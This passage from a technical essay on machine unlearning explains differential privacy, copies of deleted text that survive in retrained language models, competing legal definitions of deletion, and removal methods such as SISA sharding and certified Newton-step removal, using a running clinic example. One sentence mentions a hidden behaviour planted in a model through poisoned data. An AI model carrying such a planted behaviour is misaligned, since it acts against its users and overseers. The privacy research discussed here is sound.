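The theorem concerns a task built for the purpose, so it is less clear how much this matters for ordinary models, but there is some evidence that it does. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removal made membership inference easier for many retained images in a test on an image classifier. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the attack to sort points into removed, retained and unseen. The model's confidence tends to change most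 on removed points, and it tends to be higher on both removed and retained points than on unseen ones.

### Hiding each record can leave a group's influence

An example of the opposite failure needs a larger dataset, in this case 1,000 people's values, all between 0 and 20, with a mean of 9. The 400 values marked for removal average 12, and the other 600 average 7. The organisation wants to publish the mean without revealing anyone's value.

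Replacing one person's value changes the total by at most 20, so it changes the mean by at most $20/1000 = 0.02$. The organisation adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale, which is the typical size of the noise, is 0.02. The differential privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible effect of one record divided by this scale, so $\varepsilon = 0.02/0.02 = 1$.

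The published figure will be very close to 9, because the noise exceeds 0.1 less than 1% of the time. The noise still limits what the figure reveals about any one person. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person's value was in the data. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the published figure can multiply those odds by at most 2.72, which would raise the attacker's confidence to 73%. An organisation that finds 73% too high can add more noise.

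The noise also stops an attacker from recovering the 30 by subtraction. If one person leaves and the organisation publishes a new noisy mean for the remaining 999, the attacker has to multiply each mean by about 1,000 to get the totals to subtract. This also multiplies the noise, to a typical size of 20, which is as large as the whole range of possible values. Each extra release still reveals a little more, so the organisation cannot keep publishing new means indefinitely.

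Suppose all 400 marked people want their influence removed, and the organisation leaves the published mean unchanged. Each of them remains hidden, but the published mean is still close to 9, and without them it would have been 7. Someone who knew only that the figure came from one of the two datasets could tell which one by checking whether it was above or below 8, and would almost never be wrong. The two means are 2 apart and the noise has a scale of 0.02, so the organisation would need $\varepsilon = 2/0.02 = 100$ to call them indistinguishable under the definition. That guarantee would be meaningless, because it allows the probability of a result to differ between the two datasets by a factor of up to $e^{100}$, a number with 44 digits.

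For one person, the two goals are nearly the same. Removing one of the 1,000 values moves the mean by at most 0.02, the same limit as for replacing one. The noisy mean with that person is therefore within $\varepsilon = 1$ of the noisy mean without them, so the organisation can leave the figure unchanged and still satisfy the definition of influence removal. The same inequality limits how well membership inference can work. Triantafillou and colleagues describe removing one example from a differentially private model as a "no-op", an operation that changes nothing.

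The goals differ for a group because small effects in the same direction add up. Each marked value raises the mean by about 0.005 on average, far less than the noise, but 400 of them raise it by 2. The standard bound for $k$ records, $k\varepsilon$, covers the worst case. Here the bound is 400, which is four times the actual figure because the marked values are not all at one extreme. An attacker's advantage against any one person does not grow with $k$, since that person is still one record among 1,000.

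Even so, hiding each record does not hide everything about the group. If the organisation later publishes a noisy mean of about 7 for the 600 people who stayed, anyone can work out that the other 400 averaged $(1000 \times 9 - 600 \times 7)/400 = 12$, typically to within about 0.1. This reveals no individual's value, but it could be unwelcome if the 400 are the patients of one doctor. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If 50 of the clinic's letters concern the same patient, $\varepsilon = 1$ per letter guarantees only $\varepsilon = 50$ for that patient, so the clinic should calculate its noise for all of one person's letters together.

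### A removed text can survive in its copies

In the five-value example, the attacker needed the old mean. But a retrained model can also fail identifiability removal on its own if the retain set contains copies of the removed points.

Liu and colleagues trained language models from scratch on about 34 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models had between 350 million and 2.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The researchers prompted each model with the openings of all the training documents and collected the 50-token passages it completed word for word, about 77,000 for the smallest model and 176,000 for the largest. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and retrained the models from scratch.

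The retrained models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. The researchers searched the original data for a random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one, which the exact-match filter had missed because of small differences. They also tried stricter filters. After the strictest, which deleted any stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1% of the passages. Many of these were patterns a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage independently.

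Deleting more copies therefore solves most of the problem, but searching for matching strings of words can miss some of them. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that existing models were unlikely to have seen, including part of a news article and a blog post. They created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text, for instance by replacing tokens at short intervals with random ones. No version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After a little training on versions of a tweet with half the tokens replaced, even a model with 500 million weights reproduced the tweet word for word. Similarly, a clinic's referral notes and replies could contain fragments of a patient's letter that a search for the letter would not find.

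The same happens with images. CommonCanvas drew Mickey Mouse after learning his appearance from people's holiday photos. Bogen and colleagues add that a model may produce a particular phone number even after a developer has removed every document containing it, because the model has learned the format of phone numbers. This is a weaker threat than a near-copy because, unless something in the prompt or the data points to the right number, the model can produce it only by chance, and the attacker cannot tell it from the wrong ones.

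In all these cases influence removal has succeeded by definition, since the model is the retrained reference. Whether identifiability removal has also succeeded depends on which part of it the request concerns. The removed passage is no longer in the training data, so nobody can correctly infer that it is. Liu and colleagues call the output of such a passage "completion" and reserve "extraction" for text that was in the training data. This distinction doesn't matter to a patient whose diagnosis appears on the screen. If the request is to make a letter unrecoverable, the limit $\tau$ has to be absolute, because a limit set at whatever the retrained reference reveals would allow every leak that comes from copies. To meet an absolute limit, the clinic would have to find those copies and mark them as well.

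### Definitions of deletion that do not require retraining

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) used tools from cryptography to propose a stricter definition of deletion that does not rely on the retrained reference. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, call it deletion-as-confidentiality. After a person, Alice, deletes her data, both what the organisation stores and everything other people have seen must look as if she had never taken part. The organisation that published the exact means of 10 and 5 fails, because other people saw a figure that depended on the 30.

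Cohen, Smith and colleagues object that this definition rules out ordinary services. People read Alice's posts on a public message board before she deletes them, so no such board could comply. Their alternative, deletion-as-control, lets the organisation use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, what it stores may depend on her only through her effects on other people. For example, if Bob copied one of her posts before she deleted it, his copy can stay.

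They check this with a thought experiment. In the first run, the organisation deals with Alice and everyone else, and Alice deletes her data. In the second, the same organisation starts again without Alice and receives exactly the messages that the others sent in the first. It complies if its final stored state in the first run could almost as easily have come from the second. More precisely, it must be possible to choose the organisation's random numbers for the second run so that it ends in the same state, except with probability $\delta$, and so that those numbers are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable from ordinary random ones.

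An organisation that trains a model once with differential privacy, publishes it and deletes the data satisfies deletion-as-control without ever updating the model. Cohen, Smith and colleagues point out that this is very different from retraining. If everyone in the dataset asks for deletion, retraining would leave a useless model trained on no data, while deletion-as-control lets the organisation keep a model that works as well as it did at the start.

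Cohen, Smith and colleagues defend this as a reasonable reading of the law, since the GDPR gives the right to erasure to individuals and each individual had almost no effect on the model. Thudi and colleagues disagree, arguing in a 2022 paper that a definition an organisation can meet by doing nothing is not well defined. Cohen, Smith and colleagues reply that if a person has almost no influence on a model, there is nothing left to remove. This holds for one person but not for the 400 people above. Cohen, Smith and colleagues accept this limit, and say differential privacy should not protect a company from an order to delete a model it built with improperly collected data.

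Lu and colleagues relax the retraining condition in another way, by asking what an attacker could obtain. Suppose the clinic had trained on a random 1,000 of its 10,000 letters and deleted the other 9,000. If 10 of the 100 marked letters were among the 1,000, the clinic could retrain on the remaining 990. This isn't strictly influence removal, because running the whole procedure again on the retain set would mean drawing a new sample of 1,000 letters, and a model trained on 990 letters is not quite the same as one trained on 1,000. But even someone who stole everything the clinic still stores would learn nothing from it about the 10 letters.

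Their definition therefore compares everything the system stores after removal with what it would store after training on a smaller set of letters, without the marked ones. The clinic has to choose that smaller set before it knows which letters people will mark. Lu and colleagues prove that the unmarked letters in the smaller set reveal no more about the marked letters than the full retain set would. If the system stores all its data, the definition is as strict as the usual one. This gives organisations a reason to keep less data, but the definition does not cover an attacker who saved the old model.

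Cohen, Kohen and colleagues' definition focuses on protecting the people whose data remain. An attacker who sees the first release and then requests deletions must learn nothing more about the remaining data than the first release and the deleted values already revealed. Releasing the exact mean meets this condition, because anyone who knows the old mean of 10 and the deleted value of 30 can already calculate the new mean of 5. The definition does not protect the deleted value. They say one could argue that Alice accepts this risk if she knows about it when she requests deletion.

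The two examples with means show how much these definitions disagree. In the second one, the organisation also deletes its stored values.

| Definition | Exact mean of five values, recomputed without the 30 | Noisy mean of 1,000 values, unchanged after 400 people leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining equivalence (influence removal) | Met | Not met |
| Deletion-as-confidentiality | Not met | Met for each person, not for the group |
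| Deletion-as-control | Met | Met for each person, not for the group |
| Protection of undeleted data | Met | Met |

An organisation that promises "deletion" could mean any of these. A person who wants their own record hidden should therefore ask about the attacker and the earlier releases, and a rights holder who wants the benefit withdrawn should ask about the group.

### Removal versus suppression

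Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which targets the data that shape a model's weights, from suppression, which targets its outputs. Neither can replace the other. A developer can suppress outputs by training the model further, by editing its weights directly, or by leaving the model unchanged and adding a filter to the system around it.

Removal in their sense is one way to achieve influence removal. Suppression does not achieve it, because the weights or outputs will not match those of a retrained model. Identifiability removal does not correspond to either category. An output filter that reliably blocks the clinic's 100 letters could be enough against people who can only send questions to the model, but not against someone with the weights. A model could also lose the wording of the letters from its weights but still recognise the disease. This goes further than suppression, but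 the letters still influence the model.

A method's label is not good evidence of what it does. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression. They then review findings that many methods intended for removal may in practice work like suppression.

### Untraining versus unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" to mean removing the influence of the marked examples, and "unlearning" to mean also removing what unmarked examples taught the model about the same concept. The reference for unlearning is therefore a model trained without any example of the concept.

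Suppose nobody marked 30 other letters about the rare disease, so they are in the retain set. After untraining, the clinic's model should match one trained on all 9,900 letters in that set, which may still recognise the disease because of those 30. After unlearning, it should match one trained on only the 9,870 letters that contain nothing about the disease. After identifiability removal, it can keep everything it learned about the disease from all 130 letters, as long as nobody can recover or single out any of the marked 100.

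Untraining and unlearning are the same task if the forget set contains every example of the concept. They differ most when the examples in the forget set have low memorization scores, both individually and as a group. Untraining then barely changes the model, while unlearning may require a large change.

Triantafillou and colleagues offer their definition of unlearning only as a sketch. A developer may not be able to list every example of a concept, and a few marked examples can fit more than one concept. The clinic's 100 letters could represent the rare disease, all the diseases that one specialist treats, or that specialist's writing style. An image model learns some abilities, such as detecting edges, from nearly every picture it sees, so there is no natural set of pictures to leave out of the reference.

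## Deciding whether useful information may stay

After identifiability removal, the clinic's model may still recognise the rare disease better than it would have without the marked letters. Whether the clinic may keep that improvement depends partly on values, but the clinic first needs to know how large it is.

### Three parts of what the letters taught

The model learned three kinds of information from the 100 marked letters. Identifying detail is anything that lets someone recover a letter or single it out, such as a name or a very unusual set of symptoms. Shared information also appears in the retain set. For example, the 30 unmarked letters about the disease describe its main symptoms. The rest is attributable information, such as an early warning sign that appears in many of the marked letters and in none of the other 9,900. The model can recognise that sign only because of the marked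 letters.

Influence removal keeps only the shared information. Identifiability removal has to take out the identifying detail but may leave the attributable information.

Suppose the clinic tests three models on letters about new patients who have the rare disease, and counts how often each model recognises it:

| Model | Accuracy on new rare-disease patients |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 80% |
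| Retrained reference (average of several runs) | 62% |
| Model whose marked letters are merely unrecoverable | 77% |

The marked letters raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. The clinic chose to remove the letters' identifiability rather than their influence, so the model with unrecoverable letters keeps 15 of those points. It lost the other 3 along with the identifying detail.

Whether information counts as shared or attributable depends on the rest of the data. If 200 new patients allow the clinic to train on letters that mention the early warning sign, a new reference might score 79%, and nearly all of the 15 points would become shared information. The classification also depends on how many letters are marked. A reference trained without just one marked letter might score 80% too, so the dispute over retention is mostly about groups of letters.

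*LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) divides what an image model learned into two parts instead of three. "Global" information comes from features that many pictures share, such as the body shape of cats. "Subset-specific" information comes from particular pictures, such as one cat's fur pattern, and the method aims to remove only that. The division has no separate part for attributable information and doesn't need one, because the paper assumes that the retain set still contains pictures of cats. Without those pictures, it notes, removal would eliminate the global information too.

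### The case for keeping attributable information

Researchers on differential privacy have long argued that learning a general fact does not violate anyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, give the example of a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies had shown before he was born that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that he smokes can infer that his risk is high. They argue that this inference does not violate his privacy, and that concluding otherwise would "define science to be a privacy attack".

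Bun and colleagues were replying to a paper by Kenny and colleagues about the 2020 US census. Kenny and colleagues had predicted people's ethnicity from their names and addresses about as accurately with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data, and concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues answer that such a prediction is about a name and a place rather than a person, since it can change when someone moves across the country. The clinic could run a similar check. If its model flags the disease as possible in anyone with the early warning sign, and stops doing so when a tester deletes the sign from the letter, the answer comes from the sign and not from the memory of a patient.

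Frank McSherry, who helped to invent differential privacy, drew a related distinction between "your secrets" and "secrets about you" in two blog posts in 2016. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (Hehir, Niu and Slavković, 2025) summarises "your secrets" as what others can learn only if you share information about it, while "secrets about you" include anything sensitive that concerns you, whatever its source. Differential privacy protects your secrets but offers no general guarantee for secrets about you.

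Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, express the same idea in terms of cause and effect. They distinguish a person's actual health from the record they hand over. Differential privacy limits how much the record can change the published result, but it doesn't limit what the result reveals about the person's health, because other people's records may reveal that too. On this view, a patient can expect the clinic to hide their letter, but not to give up general knowledge about their disease.

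Removal can also harm people who made no request. If the clinic chose influence removal, its model would miss the disease in 15 more of every 100 new patients who have it. Patients with common diseases would hardly notice, because thousands of retained letters cover their conditions. Feldman argues more generally that limiting memorization can disproportionately harm less frequent groups. Some of the people who asked for removal might also suffer if their relatives develop the same disease and go to the same clinic.

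A developer who tries too hard to erase the marked points can expose them. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* that continued training against the marked data can make a model treat it differently from data it has never seen, and so make membership inference easier. With one standard method, the model's error on the marked text sometimes rose past that of a retrained model and kept rising.

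Suppose the clinic's model is right about 77% of new rare-disease letters, but the clinic has trained it to fail on 95% of the marked ones. An attacker who guesses "marked" whenever the model gets a letter wrong would say it for 95% of the marked letters and 23% of the new ones, an advantage of 0.72. A smaller mismatch also leaks information. If the clinic instead lowered accuracy on the marked letters to 62%, to match the reference, but left it at 77% for new patients, the error rates would be 38% and 23%, an advantage of 0.15. A clinic that keeps the attributable information must therefore let the model use it on the marked letters too.

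This is a reason not to force errors, but it doesn't count against influence removal done properly. The retrained reference would score about 62% on both marked and new letters, so its mistakes would not reveal which letters were marked.

### The case for removing it

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. The clinic's 15 points fit this description. So would a stylistic habit, or a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted with poisoned data. They argue that a method designed to preserve such a capability may be very useful but isn't machine unlearning. A model that matches the retrained reference must lose the capability to the extent that the reference lacks it, even if the model becomes less useful. They acknowledge that this is often uncomfortable, because many forget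 sets contribute to performance that people want.

The main example concerns mathematical reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by another company's leading language model. Several companies forbid customers to use such outputs to train competing models. In the example, a developer does so anyway, its model gets better at mathematics, and it later receives a demand to unlearn the traces. The developer could make the model refuse every problem in them, and would pass any test that used only those problems. But the model would keep the better general reasoning that made the traces worth taking. The complaint is almost entirely about this attributable information and has little to do with the identifying detail.

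Consent is a further reason for removal. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) point out in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* that their field uses "privacy" for what law and ethics often call confidentiality, the protection of sensitive information. In law and ethics, privacy means a person's control over their information and freedom from intrusion. The argument about Mr. S shows that a general fact doesn't breach confidentiality, but it doesn't resolve the objection of a patient who shared their history to get treatment and doesn't want to help build a product, even if the clinic hides the letter well.

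Kifer and colleagues add that someone whose record barely affects an analysis might still strongly prefer that nobody had run it. If all 100 patients object to the use of their letters, a guarantee about one letter at a time does not address their complaint, because they want the model that the clinic could have built without any of their letters.

McSherry's distinction also applies differently when the request comes from a group. No single patient's letter was necessary for the model to learn the early warning sign, so the sign is not any one patient's secret. But the model could learn it only because the data included these 100 people's letters, so it is something like the group's secret. Mr. S's case differs because the studies that revealed his risk did not use his data.

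A developer who keeps the attributable information may also gain an unfair advantage over competitors who asked permission or paid for their data. Letting the developer keep it would reward training without permission. US orders to delete whole models are meant to remove that incentive.

Finally, general knowledge about a very small group can expose the people in it. Suppose 40 of the marked letters concern one extended family from one village, and the model learns to associate the disease with anyone from there. Nobody can recover a letter, but an employer who asks the model about a job applicant from the village gets a strong hint about the applicant's health.

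Tschantz and colleagues describe a similar problem with a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so her health can influence the result through her own record and through his. Her total effect can be up to twice the limit differential privacy sets for one record. Kifer and colleagues likewise warn that differential privacy does not necessarily hide secrets embedded in many people's data. Their example is a genome, which contains information about close relatives.

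Some researchers therefore say that inference from other people's records can be harmful. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, call it "non-independent reasoning" and write that it can disclose private information when it is accurate. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) uses the term "inferential privacy" for a stricter standard that limits such inferences. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) argues that privacy protection should leave statistical inferences intact, but grants that people may not want them because they can raise the price of health and life insurance.

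### How each side answers the other

A clinic that wants to keep the 15 points can accept what Yoon and colleagues say about the word "unlearning". They agree that preventing disclosure is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs, and they decline to say which objective is preferable. Their argument requires the clinic to describe its choice accurately, but that argument alone doesn't require it to delete anything. The clinic can give this answer to a patient who fears exposure, but it doesn't help the developer who used the reasoning traces, because their owner objects to the capability.

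Someone who thinks the clinic benefits unfairly could ask it to pay for the benefit instead of destroying it, for instance by funding treatment for the disease. The clinic would then bear the cost, and new patients would keep the better model. But this settles the matter only if the people who marked the letters accept the payment, because otherwise the clinic is forcing a sale on people who have already refused.

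Defenders of removal can argue that the harm to new patients need not last. The clinic can learn the same warning sign from patients who agree to share their letters, and doctors can order a laboratory test in the meantime. The strength of this argument depends on how common the disease is. A clinic might replace 100 letters about asthma within weeks, but replacing 100 letters about a rare disease could take years, and some patients may be diagnosed late in that time.

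Removal can also leave a model without the evidence it needs, so it gives plausible but wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues regard this as a separate problem from removal, since a reference model retrained without the data would make the same mistakes. The clinic could train the model to refer uncertain cases to a specialist, though a referral takes longer than a correct answer.

A strict ban on learning about one person from other people's records would rule out medical models, because they diagnose new patients that way. *Inferential or Differential* itself cites a proof that no statistical database can meet the absolute standard of revealing nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. For small groups, the clinic can apply a narrower rule by keeping the link between the warning sign and the disease and removing the one between the village and the disease. This may make the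 model somewhat less accurate, because people from the village are more likely to have the disease. A doctor can make up for part of the loss by asking about family history.

Keeping the information is easiest to defend when a patient objects to exposure, the knowledge is about symptoms, and other patients depend on it. It is hardest to defend when the data's owner objects to the training itself and the developer benefits most.

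### Whether the parts can be separated

All this assumes that the clinic can remove the identifying detail and keep the attributable information. Feldman's long-tail argument, that a model must memorize single examples to do well on rare cases, is a reason to doubt this. Feldman assumes that a model's answer about one member of a group tends to carry over to the others, which he calls "coupling". The memorized answer that makes a point identifiable can then also be the answer the model applies to new people.

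In Feldman's calculation for 50,000 samples, each of these single examples that a model fails to fit adds, on average, at least 0.47 mistakes per 50,000 new cases. If the example belongs to the rarest kind, failing to fit it adds only about 0.09 mistakes. The clinic may be no better than the training procedure at distinguishing useful single examples from useless ones. A letter about an odd form of the disease could describe a variant that will recur or a coincidence.

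Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of ImageNet images that fit this account. In each pair, a memorized training image clearly helped the model classify a particular test image. The pairs included 1,462 different test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of those depended strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images visibly resembled each other.

Feldman and Zhang also tried to measure memorization with less computation by retraining only the last layer of a network, on top of earlier layers that had already learned from all the data. This method completely failed to detect memorized examples. They take this as evidence that most memorization happens in the network's deeper representation of the images, so the clinic probably couldn't remove it by replacing the last layer.

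*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested the idea by blocking memorization while a model trained on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images. With memorization blocked, the model did not learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved and sometimes didn't. The threshold of 80 comes from one image model and one strength of the penalty, so it is a poor guide to how many letters a clinic would need. Still, the pattern matches Feldman's account, in which memorization matters most where data are scarce.

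The loss could extend to new combinations of memorized features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* proves that memorization helps with these combinations in a simple linear model, but in experiments with neural networks the benefit depended on the network's design.

However, Feldman's theorem is about memorized answers, not whole records. To recognise an unusual form of the disease, the clinic's model has to connect symptoms with a diagnosis, but it doesn't need the patient's name or the wording of the letter. The clinic can therefore hope to remove those without losing accuracy. The difficulty arises when the symptoms themselves identify the patient.

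Suppose 90 of the marked letters describe the usual course of the disease, and each of the other 10 describes a different unusual form. The model could lose any one of the 90 and still recognise the usual course, so this knowledge doesn't reveal whether a particular patient's letter was used. But the model learned each unusual form from one patient's letter, so someone who knows that patient's symptoms could type them in, see a confident diagnosis, and infer that the letter was in the training data. To prevent this, the clinic has to give up most of the model's ability to recognise those 10 forms. That would explain the 3 points lost in the worked example, if 3 of every 100 new patients have one of the unusual forms.

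The three parts are thus easiest to separate when a model can learn the same thing from many marked points, and they may be inseparable when only one point provides it. Most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers, and a language model already trained on medical textbooks may depend less on individual letters.

### Questions to answer and record

A clinic that considers keeping attributable information should write down its answers to these questions before it decides:

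- Do the people who marked the letters object to exposure or to the use of their data? If they object to the use, keeping the 15 points does not answer them, however much it helps other patients.
- How much of the model's ability is attributable? The clinic should record the test it used, the number of retrained models and how much their scores varied. If single runs of the reference range from 57% to 67%, a difference of 3 points means little. Where retraining costs too much, Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute such as the last version saved before the marked data came in, provided the developer explains what it can't show.
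- Has the clinic counted earlier requests? If patients mark 10 letters at a time, each batch may seem to make no difference. The clinic should compare its model with one trained without all 100.
- Who would bear the loss, and for how long? The answer should include the number of patients affected, the consequences of a missed diagnosis, and the time needed to collect similar letters with consent.
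- Who profits from keeping the information, and did the people in the letters agree to that? If the clinic offers payment instead of removal, it should record whether they accepted.
- Whom does the retained knowledge describe? Testers can write invented letters and change one detail at a time. If the diagnosis changes with the village or the surname, the model has learned something about a small group of people.
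- Does any of the knowledge come from a single letter? If so, the clinic should treat it as identifying detail, even if it is medically useful.
- What will the clinic tell the people who asked? It could truthfully say that tests found no way to recover their letters or single them out, and that the model still performs better because it trained on them. It should not say that the model is the same as if it had never seen the letters.

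## Removing influence: the methods and what they need

If the clinic decides it isn't allowed to keep the attributable information, it needs a model that matches the retrained reference. The methods it can use to get one depend largely on what it stored when it trained the original model.

### Full retraining

The clinic can build the retrained reference from the 9,900 retained letters, the training code and the settings, without the old model. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that retraining is often infeasible for someone with restricted access to the original data. A company that had bought only the finished model from the clinic could not build the reference.

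Retraining a small model without the marked data takes one more training run. For a very large model, Bogen and colleagues note, the developer has to throw away all the earlier training, including the benefits of data nobody objected to. Finding the marked data can also take a lot of work. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens of text.

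Many developers already retrain their models periodically to keep them up to date, and Liu suggests that they could leave the marked data out of the next scheduled run. Until then the old model stays in use, so a patient who fears exposure may need suppression.

### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, make retraining cheaper by limiting how much of the model each point can affect. They call their scheme SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The clinic would apply it like this:

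1. It splits its 10,000 letters at random into ten shards of 1,000, with each letter in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The ten models exchange no information during training.
3. It divides each shard into ten slices of 100 letters. It trains the shard's model on slice 1 and saves the weights, then continues on slices 1 and 2 together and saves them again, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
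4. To answer a question, it asks all ten models and takes a majority vote.

When a patient asks for deletion, the clinic looks up the letter's shard and slice. It goes back to the weights it saved before adding that slice and continues training from there without the letter. The clinic didn't train the other nine models on the letter, so they stay as they are.

This removes the influence exactly, but the retrained reference is also a set of ten voting models rather than the single model that ordinary training would have produced. Liu summarises the appeal of such schemes as "The algorithm is the proof", because if the clinic follows the steps correctly, nobody has to measure whether the influence has gone.

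The clinic has to plan for this before it trains anything. It must keep all the letters, a record of where each one went, and 100 saved sets of weights.

The saving depends on how many deletions arrive together. With $N$ letters, $S$ shards and a batch of $K$ random deletions, Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that the expected number of letters to retrain on is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K$$

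The term $(1 - 1/S)^K$ is the chance that all $K$ deletions miss a particular shard. Without the extra saving from slices, the clinic's costs would be:

| Deletions in one batch | Shards affected, on average | Letters to retrain on | Letters in a full retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 999 | 9,999 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4,090 | 9,995 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 9,546 | 9,970 |
| 100 | practically all 10 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

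SISA would therefore save the clinic no work if all 100 requests came at once. In the experiments, too, the benefit of sharding disappeared when requests exceeded about three times the number of shards. If the clinic had to handle the 100 requests one at a time, the total work would equal about ten full retrainings instead of 100.

Slices help less than shards. With ten slices, the clinic still has to redo 70% of the affected shard's training on average, and adding more slices can't bring that below two thirds. This is because the later stages train on the most data and take the most computation, and nearly every deletion forces the clinic to repeat them.

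Sharding lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. SISA handled 8 deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, and 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of images with the correct label among the model's top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points.

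Accuracy fell much less when each shard's model started from a network already trained on other images: the drop was about 4 points with ten shards of CIFAR-100. This approach works for influence removal only if nobody can request deletion of the data used to train the starting network.

Splitting the data into shards reduces accuracy most on rare cases. Each shard would contain only about 13 of the clinic's 130 letters about the rare disease. If only one letter describes an unusual form, nine of the ten models are trained without it, and they will probably outvote the one that was trained on it.

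Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that people are likely to delete, so that many requests affect few shards. If the clinic put all its rare-disease letters in one shard, the 100 deletions would affect only one model, but that would also be the only model trained on letters about the disease. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping may make predictions less fair.

Voting suits a model that picks from a fixed list of answers, such as diagnoses, but not one that generates data. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) instead has each model generate part of the data and then joins the parts. The exact guarantee also assumes that deletion requests do not depend on the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) provides a guarantee for requests that do, using a modified scheme that draws the shards independently of one another.

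### Certified removal by a single correction

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, correct the finished weights with a calculation instead of training again. Their method is for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights $w$ that minimise the total loss over $n$ points:

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

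Here $\ell$ measures the error on one point, and the last term keeps the weights small, with $\lambda$ setting its strength.

The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L$, is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. At the minimum, $w^*$, all the slopes are zero. Suppose the clinic now deletes the last point, which leaves the dataset $D'$. The total loses that point's share, so the slopes at $w^*$ are no longer zero:

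$$\nabla L(w^*; D') = -\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \lambda w^* + \nabla \ell(w^{*\top} x_n, y_n)$$

$\Delta$ is the deleted point's own gradient, including its share of the last term.

To find the new minimum, the clinic also needs to know how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. The Hessian, $H = \nabla^2 L(w^*; D')$, is a square table of these rates, with one row and one column for each weight. If the rates were constant, the slopes at any other weights $w$ would be $-\Delta + H(w - w^*)$. Setting this to zero gives the corrected weights:

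$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

This is one step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding where a function is zero.

The same formula removes 30 from the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. The mean is the number $w$ that minimises the sum of $\frac{1}{2}(w - x_i)^2$, with no $\lambda$ term, so $w^* = 10$. The gradient for 30 is $10 - 30 = -20$. Each of the four remaining values adds 1 to the Hessian, so $H = 4$. The corrected mean is $10 + (-20)/4 = 5$, exactly what the organisation would get by recomputing the mean from those four values.

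The step is exact because the Hessian of a squared error is constant. In logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer, the Hessian changes with the weights, so the step lands only near the new minimum and a small gradient remains. Guo and colleagues prove that, with inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, the size of this gradient is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

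Even a tiny remaining influence can reveal that a deleted point was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each training point affects only one weight, and that weight is zero unless the point was in the data. If the correction leaves the weight at 0.001, anyone who sees the weights knows that the point was there.

The clinic therefore has to add noise during the original training. It draws a random vector $b$ and adds $b^\top w$ to the loss, which changes each slope by a random amount. If $b$ is usually much larger than the leftover gradient, someone who inspects the corrected weights cannot reliably tell that leftover from a slightly different draw of $b$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, each entry of $b$ needs a standard deviation about 4.4 times the largest leftover gradient.

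The leftovers from successive deletions add up, and the amount of noise limits how large their total can be. The clinic keeps a running total and retrains from scratch, with new noise, when the next deletion would exceed the limit. Deleting many points in one step reaches the limit faster than deleting them one at a time. The worst-case leftover for 100 separate deletions is 100 times that for one, but for a single batch of 100 it is about 10,000 times as large. The clinic must have added the noise in advance, and it must keep both the running total and the retain set, which it needs to compute the Hessian.

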